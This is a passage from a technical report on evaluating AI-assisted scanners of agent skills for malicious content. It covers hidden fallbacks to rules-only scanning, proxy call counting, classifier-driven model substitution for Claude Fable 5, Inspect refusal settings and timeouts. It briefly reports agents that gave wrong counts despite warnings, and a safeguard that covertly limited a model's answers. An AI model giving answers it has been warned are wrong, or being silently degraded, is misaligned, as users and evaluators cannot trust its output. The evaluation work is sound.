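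SkillSpector's exit codes don't show whether a completed scan used the model, so a script also has to read the JSON metadata. According to NVIDIA, 0 means a risk score of 50 or less, 1 means a higher score and 2 means an error such as bad input or an internal failure. SkillSpector can also run as a server that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. It then returns the fields `llm_used` and `scan_mode`, which NVIDIA added so that nobody mistakes a low score from a rules-only scan for a clean result from a full scan.

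None of these fields records how many calls succeeded. SkillSpector makes several calls per skill, and NVIDIA does not define `llm_available` in more detail, so the value could be "true" even if some of those calls failed.

In August 2026, NVIDIA changed how SkillSpector handles failed calls and malformed replies:

| Version | Documented behavior |
|---|---|
| 2.8.2 | In a check for misleading tool descriptions, a malformed reply no longer ends the scan at once. The scanner retries once, then sets aside the affected batch. |
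| 2.9.1 | The scanner retries after temporary connection errors. Other provider errors fail immediately. |
| 2.9.2 | All model-based analyzers retry after malformed replies. If the last retry fails, the request fails. |
| 2.9.3 | If the last retry fails, the scanner skips the affected work and marks the report as degraded and incomplete. |

These entries come from the release notes for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.8.2* (2026), *SkillSpector v2.9.1* and *SkillSpector v2.9.2*, and from the notes for 2.9.3 described earlier. The first and last versions were released four days apart. A model that often returns malformed JSON would cause failed requests in 2.9.2 and degraded reports in 2.9.3, so an evaluation script written for one version could mishandle the other. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Sanko and Tian tested any of these four versions. An evaluator should install an exact version, keep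 it for the whole comparison and read the release notes before upgrading.

### Setting the mode and making a test call

The evaluator should set the mode explicitly even when it is the default. For a rules-only run of SkillSpector, the flag `--no-llm` turns off model analysis whatever credentials are present. Removing the API keys is not a safe substitute, because two supported providers, `claude_cli` and `codex_cli`, use an existing login on the same machine instead of a key. SkillSpector also falls back to an OpenAI key if the chosen provider has no credential.

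For an assisted run, the evaluator should set the provider and model by name and remove the credentials of every other provider from the environment. If the intended key is missing, the scanner then has no other account to use. (A provider or gateway can still substitute another model after accepting the request.)

Before starting the batch, it is worth testing the account by sending one request straight to the provider, with the same key and model name the scanner uses. A second test should go through the scanner and the script that collects its results, because either can introduce a fault.

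Scanning one of the longest skills in the collection is a better test than sending a one-line greeting, which will succeed even if the output limit is far too low or the model can't produce the required JSON. A single scan will not trigger a rate limit, so the evaluator also needs a short trial with as many parallel scans as the real run will use.

The most informative test is to scan a skill with a deliberately invalid key, then check the exit code, the report and the row in the results table. If the row looks the same as one from a working scan, the setup hides failures. The test takes a minute and shows how the installed version handles an invalid key, which Cisco's overview leaves unclear.

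### Known cases that the rules miss

A test call shows that the model can answer, but not that its answer affects the verdict. To test everything from the model call to the verdict, the evaluator picks a few malicious skills that the scanner blocks when it uses a model but misses when it uses only rules, adds them to the run and checks the verdicts.

OASB is a good source for skill-scanner, which blocked 96.8% of its attacks with Qwen3.6 and 7.5% on rules alone. Suppose an evaluator draws five of these attacks at random and requires the scanner to block at least four. If the scanner blocks each attack independently with probability p, the chance of passing is

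P(at least 4 of 5) = 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For the assisted run, p is 0.968 and the chance of passing is 99.0%. For a rules-only run, p is 0.075 and the chance of passing is 0.015%. Requiring all five would be too strict, since a healthy assisted run would fail about 15% of the time.

The formula assumes independent cases. Five variants of the same attack are closer to one case, because a model that misses one will probably miss the others, so the attacks should differ in wording and purpose.

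An evaluator who has a rules-only control can improve on a random draw by choosing only attacks the rules missed. If the rules are deterministic, a rules-only run then catches none of the five attacks. The model still catches about 96.5% of these harder cases, so a healthy run passes about 99% of the time, as before.

Choosing cases this way matters more on other benchmarks. Mecca and colleagues cite results from MalSkillBench, which contains 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. In those results, static scanners detected 21–35% of prompt-injection and agent-control attacks, while model-based scanners detected up to 98%. With five randomly chosen attacks and a 35% detection rate, a rules-only run would pass the check about 5% of the time.

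SkillSpector needs a different check because with Qwen3.6 it blocks only 64.5% of the OASB attacks, so a healthy run would pass the four-out-of-five test 42% of the time. If the test instead uses ten attacks and requires at least four to be blocked, a healthy run passes 97% of the time and a rules-only run about 2%. Because SkillSpector's model can also clear findings, the evaluator should add some benign skills that the rules block and the model normally clears. If the review pass fails while the other analyzers work, the results on these benign skills may show the failure even when the results on the malicious ones do not.

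Known cases are good at revealing a total fallback but bad at revealing a partial one. If a random share q of the cases falls back, the chance that skill-scanner blocks each random OASB attack is 0.968(1 − q) + 0.075q. Putting this into the formula gives the chance that a faulty run passes:

| Share of cases that fall back | Chance of passing the four-out-of-five check |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% |
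| 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 100% | 0.015% |

A run that fell back to rules on one case in five would still pass the check nearly three times out of four. If all five known cases run at the start and the account runs out of credit an hour later, the check passes as it would in a normal run. Spreading the known cases over the batch and including some long skills helps, but five cases are too few. If 5% of cases fell back at random, the evaluator would need 59 known cases to have a 95% chance that at least one was affected. Even then, one missed attack would be weak evidence of a fallback, because the model itself misses about 3% of attacks.

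### Stopping instead of warning

When a model call fails, the program that runs the evaluation can keep the verdict and attach a warning, or withhold the verdict. No study has compared the two for security scanners. The nearest evidence is *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), which tested both on agents that rely on faulty data services.

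Each task asked an agent how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions. The agent had to query a local API, which returned only a count. In the faulty runs, the API mishandled the query, for example by ignoring one condition, but still reported success and returned a plausible number. Repeating the query returned the same wrong number. The team ran 36 tasks twice for each type of fault on seven open-weight models.

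Their system, SilentGuard, detects such faults by sending extra queries whose results must add up. Suppose the catalog holds 150 samples from mice and the agent asks for the female ones. The number of female mice plus the number of mice that are not female has to be 150. If the API ignores the condition on sex, both queries return 150, the sum is 300 and the program knows that the answer is wrong. Dip and colleagues then compared different ways of acting on that knowledge:

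| Action when the check fails | Wrong answers in faulty runs |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn the agent and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% |

The agents noticed the warning but gave the number anyway. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the program withheld the count, no model's rate exceeded 3.7%.

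Withholding worked only because the program had good evidence of a fault. Dip and colleagues also had a second language model judge the results and block any it judged unreliable. This left 70.8% of the answers wrong when the judge didn't have the extra queries, compared with 6.1% when it did.

The drawback is that SilentGuard answers fewer tasks. When a quarter of the tasks were faulty, it answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without a guard. On tasks without faults, the agents gave the correct answer 84.9% of the time with or without SilentGuard.

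These percentages do not apply to scanner evaluations. The agents were language models under pressure to produce a number, while the reader of a scanner's warning is usually a script, which may copy only the verdict, or a person preparing a table. A person may do better than the agents, but the experiment didn't measure that. The detection method also only partly applies. A missing model call is clear evidence that the model had no part in a verdict, much like a sum that doesn't add up. But a call can succeed without its reply being used in the verdict, and there is no equally clear check for that. SilentGuard was also less effective on faults it didn't target. On nine real APIs, with one filter name altered in the documentation, it reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%.

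The experiment supports putting the decision in code. The script that runs the scanner should leave the verdict empty if the report contains `llm_error` or is marked as degraded, or if the expected model call is missing. It should stop the whole batch after an authentication or billing error, because every later case will fail the same way. After scattered errors, it can continue with the next case as long as the failed one gets no verdict.

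### Counting model calls outside the scanner

If a scanner doesn't reliably report its failures, the evaluator should get the count from another source. One option is a proxy, a small program that receives the scanner's requests, logs each one and forwards it to the provider. Both scanners let the evaluator enter the proxy's address as the model's network address. For models on the evaluator's own machines, the serving software usually counts requests and generated tokens, and the evaluator can read these counts before and after the run. Nobody else should use the server during that time.

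The evaluator also needs to know how many calls to expect. With one prompt per skill, an assisted run of skill-scanner over 1,477 skills should produce at least 1,477 successful calls. The option `--llm-consensus-runs 3`, which repeats the model analysis and keeps the findings that most runs agree on, would triple that number. SkillSpector's calls per skill vary, and the simplest way to estimate them is to scan a few skills of different sizes and count the calls.

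The evaluator should match calls to skills, because the total still looks right if 100 skills get no call and retries add 100 calls elsewhere. Matching is easy if the scans run one at a time. In a parallel run, the proxy can search each prompt for text that occurs in only one skill, or the script can give each scan its own proxy address. Any cache of model replies should be off, since a cached reply produces no new call.

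For the rules-only control, the count should be zero. A single call means that the mode was not what the evaluator intended.

Different failures leave different traces at the proxy:

| Failure | Requests | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing key, model step skipped | none | none |
| Wrong provider | none, because they go elsewhere or nowhere | none |
| Wrong model name, rejected key, empty balance or rate limit | one or more | error |
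| Skill trimmed by the scanner | one or more | normal, but the prompt lacks part of the skill |
| Reply cut off | one or more | success status, with a length limit as the reason for stopping |
| Reply that the scanner cannot parse | one or more | normal |

Counting requests reveals only the problems in the first two rows. Counting successful replies also reveals the errors in the third row. To find trimmed skills and cut-off replies, the evaluator has to compare the prompts with the files and read the field that gives the reason for stopping. Parsing failures may leave no trace in the traffic, but the evaluator can look for them by comparing the model's replies with the scanner's findings. If a logged reply reports data exfiltration at severity HIGH and the final report has no such finding, either the parser failed or a later step removed it.

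Because of these gaps, the number of skills with a successful call is only an upper limit on the number whose verdicts used the model's output. The two numbers can differ widely when a model often returns unusable output.

### Searching the logs

After the run, the evaluator should search the scanner's logs and reports for error codes, `llm_error`, and words such as "skipped", "degraded" and "fallback". SkillSpector records only warnings and errors by default, so `SKILLSPECTOR_LOG_LEVEL` is worth setting to INFO or DEBUG before the run. Running times can also indicate a fallback. If most assisted scans take 20 seconds and some finish in half a second, the fast ones probably ran without a model.

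Searching the logs for particular words finds only what a programmer chose to log. The scanner in the first code example logs nothing, so a search would miss any fallback to rules.

Evaluations of AI agents keep transcripts of the messages and tool calls in each case. Inspect Scout is an open-source library for searching these transcripts. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, a search can use the error that ended a case, the limit that stopped it, its running time and the number of tokens used. These fields make it easy to find a case that should have used a model but used no tokens.

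A language model can also read the transcripts and look for less obvious faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes four such searches, built with Inspect Scout. One looks for tool failures, such as broken APIs, missing software and misconfigured environments, that make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The team compared the searches with human judgments on 742 transcripts. The searches found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a random manual check would probably have missed. But they also missed some problems, and their accuracy varied considerably across benchmarks and models.

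To rule out a flaw in 5% or more of the cases, Mohl and colleagues also recommend checking about 75 transcripts if people do the reading and 120 if a model does, assuming that people notice 80% of the flaws and a model 50%. If exactly 5% of the cases were flawed, the chance that human readers found nothing in 75 transcripts would be (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵, or about 4.7%.

This calculation treats the cases as independent, but fallbacks often occur in blocks. A sample from the first 75 cases would miss an outage near the end, so the evaluator should draw the sample at random from the whole run. Even if the sample contains no fallbacks, the true fallback rate could be just under 5%, and in the earlier example about 6% was enough to reverse the ranking of two scanners. Matching every skill to its calls at the proxy avoids sampling error, so manual reading is needed only for failures that the proxy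 cannot show.

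## Recording which model answered

A log of successful calls shows that some model answered, but not which one. The served model may differ from the requested one. Even a correct name doesn't fully identify what produced a verdict, because the same name can cover different versions, settings and routes, and a second model may have worked on the output.

### What one label leaves out

Providers often offer a model under both a short name and a longer, dated one. The short name is an alias that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. The dated name normally refers to one version until the provider withdraws it, so an evaluator should request the dated name where one exists. If there is only an alias, the dates of the run are the best available substitute for a version number.

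The reasoning setting, often called effort, controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort costs more and does not always help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally listed "max" as the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, but Anthropic later corrected this to "high". Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, includes the setting in its labels, such as "Claude Fable 5.1 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback)" in *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*. "Default Fallback" means that another Claude model may have answered some of the prompts.

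A customer can call a Claude model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Anthropic's API, the customer can have another model answer a request that Fable 5 declines. This setting has no effect on the three cloud services or in batch mode, according to *Fallbacks*, a page in the documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, Inspect. The same evaluation with the same model name could therefore record an answer on one service and a refusal on another.

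If a scanner sends requests through a gateway, which accepts them in one format and forwards them to many providers, the gateway's configuration can determine which model receives each request. The evaluator should therefore save that configuration along with the scanner's own. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared code scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python programs and ran one scanner, GitHub's SecLab Taskflow Agent, on GPT-5.4 through a LiteLLM gateway.

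Some scanners use several models. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI-Infra-Guard audits the servers that supply agents with tools. It sends security judgments to a strong reasoning model, code to a code-specialised model, and simple filtering to a fast, cheap one. Each can come from a different provider. The team's leaderboard for skill scanning lists one "base model" per row, which identifies the setup only if every role used that model. The choice of model matters, since false-positive rates on that leaderboard range from 1.2% to 18.7%.

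A helper model can also change a result after the scanner's own model has finished. Pellew and Raza asked the models in their benchmark to return findings as JSON, and had GPT-5 try to repair malformed replies before discarding any. This is reasonable because a test of security judgment should not depend on JSON formatting. But if a reply breaks off early, the repair model may fill in the missing part, and a result labelled Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then depend partly on GPT-5.

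An evaluator can limit this influence by first using an ordinary program to fix the simple errors. It also helps to keep each original reply next to the repaired one, count the repairs, and calculate the score with and without them. The evaluator also needs to record any model that grades results, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the study by Mecca and colleagues.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026, several evaluators had to publish scores for a model that did not answer all of their questions. Anthropic had released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 went to the public with additional classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's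 output). Two days after the release, Anthropic corrected the label "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of its System Card.

When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's web, desktop or mobile apps, the most recent Claude Opus model, then Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app notified the user. API customers got a refusal unless they had switched on a fallback.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer. An evaluator who saved only the answers would therefore have recorded them all under Fable 5, with no sign that Opus 4.8 had written some of them.

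Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and counted every answer. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, scoring 64.9. About 8% of the tasks involved a fallback, most of them science questions. The fallback rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while a separate post by Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 2% for GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

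Because Artificial Analysis published these rates, a reader can estimate how much Opus 4.8 contributed. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, and Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% on its own. If Opus 4.8 got the questions it took over right at about its usual rate, it supplied 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still lead with 49%. If it got all of them right, only 44 points would be Fable 5's own, and Fable 5 would no longer lead.

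Vals AI, another benchmarking company, also used the fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says that the API refused many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity, and names the four benchmarks mainly affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI also published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

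The two GPQA scores are enough to work out roughly how many questions Fable 5 refused. Let r be the share of refused questions, a the accuracy of Fable 5 on the questions it answered, and b the accuracy of Opus 4.8 on the ones it took over:

score with fallback = (1 − r) × a + r × b = 0.9318

score with refusals as failures = (1 − r) × a = 0.5556

The difference, r × b, is 0.376. Since b cannot exceed 1, r is at least 0.376. Since a cannot exceed 1 either, 1 − r is at least 0.5556, so r is at most 0.444. Fable 5 therefore refused between 38% and 44% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. Fable 5 was right on at least 89% of the questions it did answer, so the lower score does not mean the model is weak at science.

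Agents' Last Exam is a set of long tasks for agents. According to Snorkel AI, one of its funders, UC Berkeley RDI and the RDI Foundation lead the project. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, reported refusals on about 35% of the tasks and scored the two groups separately. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates:

| Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 gave all the answers | 22.8% |
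| Opus 4.8 gave some or all of the answers | 17.6% |
| Both groups together | 22.0% |

On the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, it scored close to GPT-5.5 (23.8%) and well above Opus 4.8 (15.8%). Over all tasks, GPT-5.5 led with 24.0%. The figures are not quite consistent. If Opus 4.8 had taken part in 35% of the tasks, the combined rate would be 21.0%. The evaluators may have defined a refused task differently in the two places, but checking this would require the number of tasks in each group.

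The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, did not score Fable 5 on its private questions. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose the questions.

None of these tests measured security scanners, where the effect could be larger. Anthropic writes in its System Card that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers detect these tasks and Opus 4.8 takes over. A collection of malicious skills contains a lot of the material that such a classifier is meant to detect. If Mecca and colleagues had switched on a fallback, their aborted Fable 5 runs might have produced a complete set of results labelled "Fable 5" that mostly measured Opus 4.8.

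### Whether to count the fallback's answers

The main argument for counting fallback answers is that they are part of the service. A hub operator choosing a scanner wants to know what it will catch in daily use, when the fallback may well be on. A score for the model without its classifiers would describe a product most people cannot buy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also quotes Anthropic's argument that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal. Anthropic adds that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback.

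LatchBio, which tests models on analyzing biological data, similarly recommends a fallback for the later Fable 5.1 because a refusal can make a user lose the work already done on a task.

The argument against is that readers expect each row in a table of models to measure the named model. With the fallback on, Fable 5 gets credit for work that Opus 4.8 did, and its score can rise when Anthropic improves the fallback. The fallback has already changed. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic's default setting could send a flagged request to Opus 4.8 or to the newer Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 answers some of Fable 5's requests, a comparison of the two also makes them look more alike than they are.

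Counting refusals as failures avoids crediting Fable 5 with the fallback model's answers, but this score also doesn't measure ability alone, because it depends on what the classifiers block. Developers who call Fable 5 through the API without setting a fallback do get these refusals, so the two scores describe what users receive with and without a fallback.

A third option is to score only the cases that the named model handled alone. This comes closest to measuring the model, but the remaining cases are not a random sample, because the classifiers select by topic. In a scanner evaluation, the classifiers might remove the most blatant attacks and leave the subtle ones. A fair comparison must score every other model on the same cases, as the Agents' Last Exam evaluators did.

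Publishing the score both ways costs little. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) does so in the release announcement itself, together with the number of tasks that involved a fallback. From these figures it is also possible to calculate the score on the tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone:

| Benchmark | Tasks with a fallback | Score with fallback | Fallback tasks as failures | Tasks without a fallback only |
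|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |

On SRE Bench, the scores of 22.9% and 10.7% correspond to 60 and 28 successes in 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (41.8%) and 32 of the 195 in which another model took part. Its score is 23% if all successes count, 11% if successes involving another model count as failures, and 42% if all tasks involving another model are excluded. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where fallbacks were rare, the three scores are within 8 points of each other.

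Vals AI's practice is specific to these announcements. In its *Methodology*, which covers all its benchmarks, Vals AI promises a fixed harness for every model but sets no rule for refusals or fallbacks. Readers comparing two of its scores therefore have to check the announcement for each model.

In long tasks, the split between "alone" and "with a fallback" is crude. LatchBio found that on most of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. The median such refusal came after about 1,900 output tokens and four shell commands. If a scanner works as an agent, one model could read most of a skill and another could give the verdict. Recording only success or failure would then hide the change of model or ignore the first model's work.

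Fallback rates reported in different units cannot be compared directly. Artificial Analysis reported a fallback rate of about 8% of tasks for Fable 5 and about 4% of output tokens for Fable 5.1. These figures do not show that fallbacks halved. One task can contain many requests, so a small share of the tokens can affect a large share of the tasks. For a scanner, the share of skills with at least one fallback is more useful, because each skill gets one verdict.

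For a scanner evaluation, one run with the fallback on is usually enough for all three scores, as long as the log records which model answered each call. The evaluator should add a run with the fallback model alone. If Opus 4.8 gives nearly the same verdicts by itself, a result labelled "Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 fallback" is little evidence of how Fable 5 performs. To compare models, the evaluator should turn the fallback off in the main run, so that it is clear which model gave each answer.

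### Refusals and fallbacks in Inspect

Inspect has settings for both choices and records the served model. According to its documentation, when a safety classifier refuses a request to a Claude model from generation 5 onwards, the API returns a normal response rather than an error. The response gives a refusal as the reason for stopping, which Inspect stores as `content_filter`.

By default, Inspect treats the refusal as the model's output. An agent may try again if the evaluator has allowed retries, and otherwise it stops. Inspect then scores the sample, usually as zero. A model that could not solve the task also gets zero, so the score alone does not show whether a refusal occurred.

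The option `fallback_models` names up to three replacements, which Anthropic's server tries in order within the same request:

```
inspect eval skill_scan.py --model anthropic/claude-fable-5 \
    --fallback-models claude-opus-4-8
```

Only a refusal by a classifier triggers the switch, so this option does not help when a server is overloaded. Anthropic also restricts which models can be replacements, and it permits only Opus 4.8 for Fable 5. If every model in the list declines, the output is the last refusal.

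After a switch, Inspect puts the served model in the `model` field of the output, where a script would look for it. A second field, `fallback`, holds the requested model, the served model and the number of requests the replacement handled. Inspect also marks the point of the switch in the message.

Later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the replacement model without another refusal. Inspect records these turns as fallbacks too, so counting only refusals would underestimate how much of the conversation came from the replacement.

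For each sample, Inspect counts the fallbacks for each pair of requested and served models and stores the counts in `model_fallbacks`. These include fallbacks in calls by subagents and by models that grade the result, such as when a grader's own request triggers a classifier. When an evaluator loads the logs as a table, the `fallbacks` column gives the total for each sample. Filtering for zero fallbacks finds the samples that the requested model handled alone, but it also excludes samples where only the grader fell back.

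When a fallback model answers, the API does not report why the requested model declined, whereas a response that ends in a refusal can include the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". To find out which classifier reacts to a collection of skills, the evaluator has to run at least part of the collection without a fallback.

The option `fail_on_refusal` makes a refusal visible by turning it into an error. By default, the first error stops the whole evaluation, so an evaluator who wants to record the refusals and carry on needs a second option:

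```
inspect eval skill_scan.py --model anthropic/claude-fable-5 \
    --fail-on-refusal --no-fail-on-error
```

The sample then fails with a message that begins "Model refusal" and gives the model, its role and the policy area. These are the main outcomes when Fable 5 declines a request:

| Setting | Output | Result for the sample |
|---|---|---|
| neither option | refusal | usually a score of zero |
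| `fallback_models` | answer from Opus 4.8 | a score for that answer, with the fallback in the log |
| `fail_on_refusal` | refusal | an error |
| both options | answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal if it also declines | a score or an error |

If an agent may retry twice after a refusal, the sample fails with an error only after three refusals in a row at the same step. Of Inspect's built-in agents, `react()` retries only if the evaluator asks for it, while `deepagent()` retries three times. A comparison between the two would therefore need the same retry setting, and the number of refusals would be worth recording even for samples that eventually succeeded.

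When the evaluator sets `fail_on_refusal` for the whole evaluation, the setting also applies to the grader. This is sensible if a grader refusal would leave the sample without a proper score. The evaluator can exempt the grader by giving it a separate setting.

The refusal error can still get lost if the scanner or agent is an outside program that Inspect connects to its models. If the program runs in the same process as Inspect and catches every exception around its model calls, it also catches the refusal error, just as the earlier scanner hid its failures behind `except Exception: pass`. If the program runs in Inspect's sandbox, the sample fails no matter how the program handles the error.

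Many skill scanners run outside Inspect. Their evaluators can get similar information from the proxy described earlier if it saves the model name and stop reason from every response. A script can then compare the requested and served model names, and leave the verdict empty after a refusal.

### Why a returned name is not proof

The name in the response is only the provider's claim, and the provider can change the service without changing the name.

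Anthropic did this openly but briefly with one of Fable 5's safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) highlights a passage in the original System Card about requests for help with frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure. The safeguard let Fable 5 answer these requests instead of refusing them or switching to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported that the answers were subject to "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

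After criticism, Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard. Willison quotes its announcement that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the System Card on June 11. Skill scans would rarely have triggered the original safeguard, which targeted work such as designing AI chips. But for the requests it did affect, the requested and served model names would have matched, and a test for fallbacks would have found nothing.

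A provider can also change its classifiers after a model is released. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, then re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier. The training company Mercor tested both releases on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a June score of 65.5%, with a margin of 6.2 points. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% for the re-release.

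Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which it says flags harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. The results fit this explanation. The score fell by 19 points for diagnosing faults from logs and similar data, but by only 2 for building and connecting systems. On APEX-Agents, which tests professional work such as consulting, the score stayed at about 43%.

Opus 4.8 scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE, 20.2 points below Fable 5's score in June. For substitution alone to lower the score by 10.7 points, Opus 4.8 would have to take over about 53% of the tasks (10.7 / 20.2), assuming it did as well on those as on the rest and had taken over none in June. That is possible for a benchmark with many debugging tasks, and switching models in the middle of a task might lower the score more than this estimate assumes. Readers could check this explanation if they had the number of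 fallbacks in each run. From the two scores and the name Fable 5 alone, they could not tell whether the service or the model had changed.

Anyone can check that other parts of an evaluation have not changed. Pellew and Raza publish hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for their labels and prompt, and fix the exact version of each program under test. Evaluators can do the same with the weights of a model on their own machines, but not with those of a hosted model.

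Evaluators can look for changes in a hosted model's behavior by repeating a fixed set of cases during the evaluation and again later, but the test is weak. At the background rate Bounite and Iklassov found for Gemini 3.8 Flash, an evaluator who repeats 100 cases should expect about 14 changed verdicts even if the provider changed nothing. If the cases are independent, chance alone would often produce anything from 7 to 21, so a moderate change in the model could easily go unnoticed.

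## Setting and recording timeouts

A scanner uses the model's answer only if it arrives before a time limit expires, even when the requested model is available and unchanged. A scanner that hits a limit may return its rule findings, an error or nothing, so the limit partly determines which verdicts the model contributes to. Several limits usually apply at once, and they can conflict.

### Limits within limits

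| Limit | Applies to | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Call timeout | one request to the model | the scanner drops the request and may try again |
| Retry limit | further attempts after a failed request | the call fails |
| Step limit | the turns or tool calls of an agent | the agent stops, perhaps without a verdict |
| Token limit | one reply, or all the text in a case | the reply breaks off, or no further calls start |
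| Case timeout | everything the scanner does with one skill | the evaluation script kills the scan |
| Run timeout | the whole batch | the remaining skills get no scan |

Suppose a scanner allows three attempts of 30 seconds each per model call, and the evaluation script allows 60 seconds per skill. If the server is too slow, the first attempt times out after 30 seconds and the script kills the scan during or at the end of the second, so the third configured attempt never starts.

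Waiting between attempts takes more time. Many programs use exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each failure. For example, *EffGen* (2026) describes an agent framework that waits 1, 2 and then 4 seconds before retrying a failed tool call. With k attempts of c seconds each and a first wait of w seconds, a call that never succeeds takes

k × c + w × (2^(k−1) − 1) seconds.

A call with three attempts of 30 seconds each and a first wait of 1 second can take up to 93 seconds, 90 for the attempts and 3 for the waits. A scanner that makes five such calls in sequence could need 465 seconds for one skill, so the case timeout must be longer than that to allow every retry.

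The names of settings can be misleading. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, lists the limits of several agents that it runs on the same model. The agent nanobot allows three retries, or four attempts in total. Hermes allows three attempts, but a lower layer of the program can also retry up to twice. If both layers apply to the same call, that call can result in nine requests.

PAST-Bench allows 25 turns per task, but each agent's internal loop runs inside a single turn, so Hermes can take 50 steps before the benchmark counts a second turn. The time limits also differ between agents, with 300 seconds for Hermes and 1,200 for Agent-Zero.

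### Running times of the skill scanners

Yang and colleagues set a time limit of 60 seconds per skill for two rules-only scanners and 900 seconds for SkillSpector. Their average running times show how much room each limit left:

| Scanner | Model | Average time | Limit | Limit / average | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | none | 0.05 s | 60 s | 1,200 | 0 |
| skillscan-security | none | 25.0 s | 60 s | 2.4 | 53 |
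| SkillSpector | none | 1.0 s | 900 s | 900 | 0 |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 160.0 s | 900 s | 5.6 | 3 |
| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4 | 134.4 s | 900 s | 6.7 | 1 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 20.5 s | 900 s | 44 | 0 |

The errors include timeouts and other failures, such as text too long for the model, and the team doesn't count each type separately. But the scanner with the least room under its time limit, which uses no model, had by far the most errors, all 53 of them on malicious skills. A time limit can therefore distort the results of a rules-only control as well as those of an assisted run.

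The team lists no time limit for skill-scanner, skill-vetter or AI-Infra-Guard. AI-Infra-Guard instead has a step limit of 80 iterations in each of its three stages.

A single AI-Infra-Guard audit with Qwen3.6 took more than 1,000 seconds, so the team turned off the model's reasoning for this scanner. At 1,000 seconds per skill, auditing all 1,477 skills one at a time would have taken 17 days. Without reasoning, audits averaged 115.9 seconds, or about two days in total. The team disclosed this practical decision, but "Qwen3.6" now refers to the model without reasoning in one row of the results and with reasoning in the others. The published results include no AI-Infra-Guard run with Qwen3.6's reasoning on, so readers can't tell how the change affected its F1 of 0.891.

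Long average scan times also make a run timeout risky. SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 needs about 66 hours to scan the whole collection one skill at a time. If a cluster stopped the job after two days, more than a quarter of the skills would go unscanned, all from the datasets last in the queue.

### Why the same limit is not equal treatment

Suppose Yang and colleagues had given every SkillSpector scan 60 seconds. No scan in their study could run much beyond 900 seconds, so an average of 160 with Qwen3.6 is possible only if at least 12% of the scans took longer than 60 seconds:

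(160 − 60) / (900 − 60) = 0.119

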